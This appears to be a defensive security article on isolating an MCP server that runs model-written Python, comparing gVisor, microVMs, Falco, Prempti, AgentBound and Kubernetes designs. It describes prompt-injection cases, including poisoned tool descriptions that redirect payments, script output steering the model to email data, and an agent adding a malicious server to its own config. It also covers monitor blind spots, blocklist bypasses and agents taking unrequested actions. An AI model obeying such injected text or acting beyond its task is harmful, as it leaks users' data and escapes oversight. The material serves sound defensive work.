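Falco's probe records calls to the host kernel. In gVisor, a script's calls go to the Sentry, so Falco on the host records only the calls that the Sentry itself makes, and the AF_ALG rule would never fire. This matters little for Copy Fail, which gVisor stops anyway, but Falco also cannot detect a script that searches the container for passwords.

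Falco could once get around this by reading events that gVisor itself supplied, as InfoQ (2022) reported of version 0.32.1. Sysdig's announcement named the Japanese company Mercari as a user. Falco's developers later found that few people used the feature and that gVisor's events lacked some of the information Falco needed. They removed the feature in version 0.44.0, so older guides that combine Falco with gVisor don't apply to current versions.

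gVisor can still export its events to other programs. *gVisor's Runtime Monitoring* explains that the Sentry can report every system call, along with other events such as the start of a container, to a separate process outside the sandbox. One such process can serve all the sandboxes on a machine. Voznika (2022), in *Threat Detection in gVisor*, gives the example of an attacker who takes over a web server, writes a script and makes it executable. The monitor recognises that this server never does so, raises an alert and can kill the container. The operator now has to write or find a program that receives these events and applies rules to them.

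An attacker who took over the Sentry could falsify its reports, but Falco on the host would then become useful again. The Sentry's normal behaviour is much narrower than a Python script's, so a Falco rule could alert the operator if the Sentry tried to start a program or open an unexpected kind of socket on the host.

A microVM also hides the script's system calls from Falco on the host, so the AF_ALG rule works there only if the operator runs Falco inside each guest. This uses memory and processor time in every microVM, which is hard to justify for sandboxes that last a few seconds. Falco on the host can still monitor Firecracker for signs that an attacker has taken it over.

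### Checking tool calls before they run

On 12 May 2026, Falco's developers introduced Prempti, an experimental program that applies Falco rules to an agent's tool calls instead of its system calls. Grasso, in *Introducing Prempti*, describes how it works with Claude Code, the only coding agent it supported at release. Before the agent runs a command or opens a file, Prempti intercepts the call and sends its details to Falco. Depending on the rules, Prempti then allows the call, blocks it and tells the agent why, or asks the user to decide. Grasso recommends starting in monitoring mode, which only logs what the rules would have done.

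Prempti can therefore prevent an action, which Falco's ordinary alerts can't do. Prempti's standard rules block access to SSH keys and cloud credentials and look for harmful changes to MCP server configurations. If Prempti had supported the Windsurf editor, a configuration rule might have stopped the attack described earlier, in which the agent added a malicious server to its own configuration.

Prempti's main limit is that it checks the call the agent declares, not what the resulting program does. If an agent compiles a program and runs it, Prempti receives the two commands but none of the program's system calls. For run_python, the declared call would contain a Python script, and a rule could at most search its text. Text rules are easy to leave incomplete. CNCF and Grasso each published a version of the same rule against passing text straight to a shell, and the CNCF version lists several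 more ways of writing the command than Grasso's.

Grasso also warns that Prempti is not a sandbox and that a determined agent might find a route it does not intercept. Prempti runs without root privileges in the user's own session. It can reduce the harm from an agent's mistakes, but it cannot act on a script that has already started.

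## How should the layers be combined for an MCP server that runs code?

A run_python server can expose its host through a server flaw, a bad setting, a runtime bug or a kernel bug. It can also cause harm without an escape if its scripts can use the network or read a credential. None of the defences described so far covers all six routes, and some interfere with each other, so an operator has to choose a combination for each deployment.

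In the table below, "prevents" means the usual attack fails as long as the defence itself is sound. "Limits" means the defence stops some attacks or reduces the damage, "detects" means it can only raise an alert, and a dash means it has little or no effect. The broker is the small program that creates sandboxes for the server. The entries are judgements based on advisories and published tests, not measured rates.

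| Failure route | Broker with a fixed template | Hardened settings | Seccomp and AppArmor | gVisor | MicroVM | No network or secrets inside | Falco on the host |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in a server outside the sandbox | Limits | – | – | – | – | – | Detects |
| Bad setting | Limits | Prevents | Limits | Limits | Limits | – | Detects |
| Runtime flaw | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | – | Detects |
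| Kernel flaw | – | Limits | Limits | Prevents | Prevents | – | Detects |
| Network reach | – | – | Limits | – | – | Prevents | Detects |
| Stolen credential | – | Limits | – | – | – | Prevents | Detects |

gVisor and microVMs protect the host best against kernel flaws, although a script in a microVM can still take over the guest kernel. Neither helps with server flaws, stolen credentials or network reach, the route that OpenAI's agents took to Hugging Face.

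The protections in a row do not simply add up, since gVisor and microVMs hide a script's system calls from Falco on the host.

### On a developer's laptop

Suppose a developer uses an agent on a laptop to analyse spreadsheets that customers send. An attacker who gets a script to run there will mainly want the developer's files, such as SSH keys and cloud credentials. All the scripts run for the same person, and nobody is on call to read alerts.

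The agent application can start run_python with the hardened command given earlier, which gives the container one read-only folder, no network and no capabilities. The application's configuration fixes this command, so the server needs no access to Docker and a broker would add little. The configuration file has to be outside every folder that a container or the agent can write to.

On a Linux laptop, adding `--runtime=runsc` puts gVisor between the scripts and the host kernel. A microVM would also work, but gVisor requires fewer changes, and scripts that add up sales figures are unlikely to run into its compatibility gaps. On a Mac or Windows laptop, Docker Desktop already runs the container in a virtual machine. The developer should share only the spreadsheet folder with the virtual machine, because an attacker who becomes root there can reach everything shared with it, as SharedRoot demonstrated.

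The server shares its container with the scripts, so a hostile script from one spreadsheet could take over the server and falsify the totals for the next spreadsheet. Restarting the server before each new batch of files removes the altered process, and Docker deletes the container and its scratch space.

Falco is not worth the effort on a laptop. A log of every script, stored outside the container, is simpler and more useful after an incident. A developer who uses Claude Code could add Prempti to guard the configuration file.

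The largest remaining risk comes from the agent's other tools. A script can print text that causes the model to send the sales figures through an email MCP server, which runs outside the container with the developer's permissions. Disconnecting that server while the agent handles files from strangers prevents this. The developer also needs to confine the other local MCP servers, because a flaw in one of them could expose the laptop no matter how well the run_python container is built.

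### In a service shared by many customers

A company that offers run_python to the public has to expect hostile scripts as a matter of routine. An attacker can simply open an account, without any prompt injection, and keep trying on machines that also process other customers' data. In a suitable design, each request passes through four steps:

1. The MCP server receives the script over Streamable HTTP, authenticates the customer and checks that any session handle belongs to them.
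2. The server passes the script and the customer's spreadsheet to the broker, which accepts nothing else.
3. The broker creates a microVM from a fixed template. The microVM contains Python and its libraries, but no credentials and no network connection.
4. The broker returns the script's output and deletes the microVM.

MCP makes authentication optional, so the operator has to add it. Errico and colleagues cite research by the security company Knostic that found more than 1,800 MCP servers on the public internet without authentication.

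The server and the broker run in separate containers, on different machines from the scripts. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the server can submit scripts and read the data that passes through it, but can't choose a sandbox's mounts or switch off its protections.

On Kubernetes, the broker's template could look like this, adapted from an example by Podala Narasimha:

```yaml
apiVersion: agents.x-k8s.io/v1alpha1
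kind: Sandbox
metadata:
  name: run-python-7f3a
  namespace: customer-scripts
spec:
  podTemplate:
    spec:
      runtimeClassName: kata
      automountServiceAccountToken: false
      securityContext:
        runAsNonRoot: true
        runAsUser: 10001
        seccompProfile: {type: RuntimeDefault}
      containers:
        - name: python
          image: registry.internal/run-python@sha256:<digest>
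          resources:
            limits:
              memory: 1Gi
              cpu: "1"
              ephemeral-storage: 512Mi
          securityContext:
            capabilities:
              drop: ["ALL"]
            readOnlyRootFilesystem: true
            allowPrivilegeEscalation: false
          volumeMounts:
            - mountPath: /workspace
              name: scratch
      volumes:
        - emptyDir:
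            sizeLimit: 512Mi
          name: scratch
```

The `Sandbox` resource comes from Agent Sandbox, a Kubernetes project for running isolated workloads such as model-written code. The resource does not provide a separate kernel by itself. Agent Sandbox's *gVisor Isolation* explains that the operator selects gVisor by adding the `runtimeClassName` field to the project's basic example. Here the field selects Kata, using the name the administrator has given it. Without the field, the cluster uses its default runtime, which usually creates an ordinary container. An admission policy can reject any pod in this namespace that lacks the field.

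Agent Sandbox suggests confirming the choice with a command that reads the field back from the cluster. Reading the kernel version from inside the sandbox is a better check, because it comes from the kernel handling the script.

The manifest does not restrict the network, so the namespace also needs a policy that blocks all outgoing connections, including domain name lookups. Direct port forwarding to a pod does not work with gVisor or Kata, so the project supplies a router that sends each request to the sandbox named in a header. Anyone can write a sandbox's name in that header, so incoming requests need a rule that allows only the broker to contact the router.

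The choice between gVisor and Kata may depend on the cloud provider. According to Podala Narasimha, Google's Kubernetes service offers a managed version of Agent Sandbox with gVisor, and Microsoft's service offers managed Kata virtual machines. Amazon's service offered neither in late 2026, so its customers had to install and patch the runtime themselves. An operator on Google's service could reasonably use gVisor, since a boundary the provider keeps up to date may be safer than a stronger one that nobody maintains.

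Falco on the host machines can alert staff if a microVM's process starts an unexpected program. Customers are still exposed to flaws in the virtual devices and in KVM. One customer's script may be able to crash a machine that serves others, as an AI agent did in Trail of Bits' test of Firecracker. Customers with especially sensitive data may need their own machines, which is the strongest level on the NCSC's scale.

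### AgentBound's permissions for each server

Both deployments depend on someone writing the right settings for each server. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) try to automate much of that work in *AgentBound*. Their system gives each MCP server a manifest, a list of the capabilities it needs, such as reading files or making network connections. They based the possible entries on Android's permissions, adapted for desktop computers.

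GPT-5-mini reads the server's source code and documentation and writes five drafts of a manifest, which GPT-5 merges into one. When the server starts, the user narrows each capability to particular folders or internet addresses. A Docker container then enforces these limits through its mounts, environment variables and firewall rules.

The researchers generated manifests for 296 popular servers and compared 48 of them with handwritten versions. The two agreed on 787 of 816 entries (96.4%). This figure makes the generated manifests look more accurate than they are, because most servers need only a few capabilities and many of the matching entries just record that a server doesn't need one. In 23 of the 29 mismatches, the generated manifest left out something the server needed. Such an error is more likely to break the server than to expose the host machine.

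The lower accuracy figure in the paper's abstract, 80.9%, comes from verdicts by the servers' own developers. The researchers asked 96 projects to check their manifests, and about three-quarters did not reply. The percentages correspond to 17 acceptances and four rejections, only 21 verdicts in total.

To test the protection, the researchers first wrote a server that steals an SSH key. When they blocked its network access, it could read the key but not send it, and when they also restricted its files, it could not read the key at all. They then tried 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections:

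- AgentBound stopped eight. These included a Google Maps server and a weather server that secretly switched to an attacker's address, and servers whose descriptions or results tricked the model into reading private files.
- It stopped one server in part, because that server combined several kinds of attack.
- It failed to stop five. One was a time server whose description told the model to redirect cryptocurrency payments made through a different server. Another had a database flaw that an attacker could exploit using access the server legitimately needed.

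Bühler and colleagues conclude that their system prevents all attacks that target system resources and exceed the permitted boundaries, which is close to true by definition. The five failures are more informative because they show how much an attacker can do within the permissions of a useful server.

In the paper's measurements of five servers, the container added about 90 to 320 milliseconds to start-up time on a Mac and 180 to 430 on Debian Linux, excluding the time to download and install the server. This delay is negligible when a server starts once and runs all day, but a service that creates a new container for every script would add it to every call. Once the server was running, typical operations took less than a millisecond longer.

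AgentBound also installs the server's package before it blocks the network. A malicious package could run code during installation and might be able to send out any files already mounted in the container. The researchers do not report testing this. Building the image in advance, without any user data present, would avoid the problem.

A run_python manifest has to allow running programs, and that permission applies to both harmless and hostile scripts. The limits on folders and addresses still help, but they largely duplicate restrictions already in the hardened command. AgentBound also relies on Docker and the host kernel, so it needs a stronger boundary beneath it to withstand a flaw like Copy Fail.

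### A reference architecture tested only on paper

Podala Narasimha's October 2026 design for Kubernetes combines seven technical layers, including identities, admission rules, sandboxes, network policy and kernel monitoring. It centres on a gateway that sits between the agent and all its tools and checks each call's arguments as well as the tool's name. The gateway also stores a fingerprint of every tool description and quarantines any server whose tool descriptions change. This check would probably have caught the server in the WhatsApp demonstration, which became malicious only after the user installed it.

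Dangerous calls need a person's approval. Each approval applies to one exact set of arguments and then expires, so an attacker who obtained approval to restart one program could not reuse it to delete another.

The components exist, and some have been in use for years, but Podala Narasimha evaluates their combination only by argument. He matches ten kinds of threat to the layers that should counter them and works through four imagined attacks. He leaves experiments on attack success, delay and cost to future work.

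One of the paper's imagined attacks resembles a hostile run_python script that looks for a Kubernetes token and then tries to exploit the kernel. In the paper's design, the sandbox contains no token, Tetragon kills any process that tries to open the token's path, and gVisor or Kata protects the host kernel. But Tetragon runs on the host, and the script's attempt to open the missing file would go to gVisor's Sentry or Kata's guest kernel, so Tetragon would probably never receive the event. The attack would still fail, but with one layer fewer than the paper counts, as an experiment would have quickly shown.

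### How many developers use a sandbox?

*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) reports an informal online survey of 80 people about AI coding agents. Of the 68 who used them, 26 (38.2%) currently ran them in a sandbox, seven had stopped doing so and 35 had never sandboxed them.

The sample cannot support an estimate for developers in general. Prasakis recruited respondents through his professional contacts, a start-up community in Zurich and groups at the Georgia Institute of Technology. A third of the agent users worked in security, so he thinks the real share of sandbox users is probably much lower. But the figure also leaves out some users, because seven of the 35 who had "never" used a sandbox said that the one built into their coding agent was sufficient. Counting them would raise the share to 49%.

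Prasakis explains low sandbox use mainly by inconvenience. Among the 33 current and former users, eight disliked having to set up their tools again, eight had trouble with networking and seven found file sharing hard or slow. These problems may explain why people stop using sandboxes, but not why so many never start. Of the 35 who had never used one, 21 had not considered it, 11 knew of no good option and four had looked into it and found it too difficult. A sandbox that the agent application turns on by default might therefore reach more people than one that is merely easier to install.

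Prasakis used the answers to build SideKernel, which runs coding agents in a microVM on a Mac. A proxy outside the microVM adds the login details for Claude, so the agent never holds them. Prasakis accepted some risks for convenience: SideKernel automatically shares the current folder with write access, and the user has to switch on the network block.

SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19 of 23 tests, and three other products passed 12. The tests check for convenient features, such as copying an image into the sandbox, and are weak evidence of resistance to attack. Prasakis ran the tests himself and acknowledges that his software has had no formal security review.

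### Official guidance

On 20 May, the NSA announced guidance for organisations that use MCP in production or where the stakes are high (NSA, 2026). It argues that secure defaults have to come from careful implementation, clearer specifications and better validation tools. This fits the two deployments above, where almost all the protection comes from choices that the protocol does not specify.

The November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol's security guidance accompanies the protocol's authorisation rules and is meant for developers of login flows, server operators and security professionals. The specification leaves enforcement to the agent application, so one conforming server can run in a microVM while another can read the user's SSH keys.

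Syed (2026) goes further, claiming in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* that the specification defines no binding security requirements. This is too strong, since the specification requires servers to validate tool inputs and, over HTTP, to check where a request came from. The document is an Internet-Draft, a proposal that anyone may submit to the internet's main standards body, and it expires on 3 December 2026 unless he renews it.

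### Combinations that nobody has tested

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews 39 papers published since 2023. Five propose ways to isolate agents, and six, including AgentBound, propose ways to control their permissions. None of the 11 compares its system with one from the other group on the same attacks. An operator therefore can't tell from this research how much AgentBound would add to gVisor, or whether either would make the other unnecessary.

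The review also found that researchers rarely test their defences against known bypasses. One of the 39 papers examined 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub and found that between 69.0% and 98.6% of them were vulnerable, depending on the type of bypass. None of the isolation or permission papers repeated its tests with those bypasses. Any gateway that tries to recognise dangerous commands from their text may be vulnerable to them too.

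Permissions may also do little to stop an agent that exceeds its task without being attacked. In another reviewed study, removing the sentence that told Claude Code what it was authorised to do raised the rate of unrequested actions from 0.0% to 17.1%. The agent may already have had permission for many of those actions. Nobody has replayed them against a permission system to see how many it would block.

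Rashidi acknowledges that his search was not exhaustive, and he infers these gaps from missing comparisons and citations, so he may have missed relevant work. For example, his collection did not include Edera's test of its microVMs on SandboxEscapeBench, although that test did not include a permission system either.

Until such experiments exist, combining products by their scores can mislead operators. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the head of the software company Coder, describes a scheme that rates 26 products on seven layers of defence. It advises operators to stack several products and take the highest score at each layer. But Falco can't monitor a script inside gVisor, so combining a high score for gVisor's isolation with one for Falco's monitoring would overstate the pair's protection. Most of the scores also come from documentation, not hands-on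 tests.

Rashidi suggests testing isolation and permission systems against a shared set of attacks, such as those in SandboxEscapeBench. For run_python, researchers could run the same scripts in the hardened container alone, then with AgentBound, with gVisor and with both. They would need to include scripts that misuse permitted data, which a test of escapes alone would miss. They would also need ordinary data-analysis scripts to count how often each combination breaks legitimate work.
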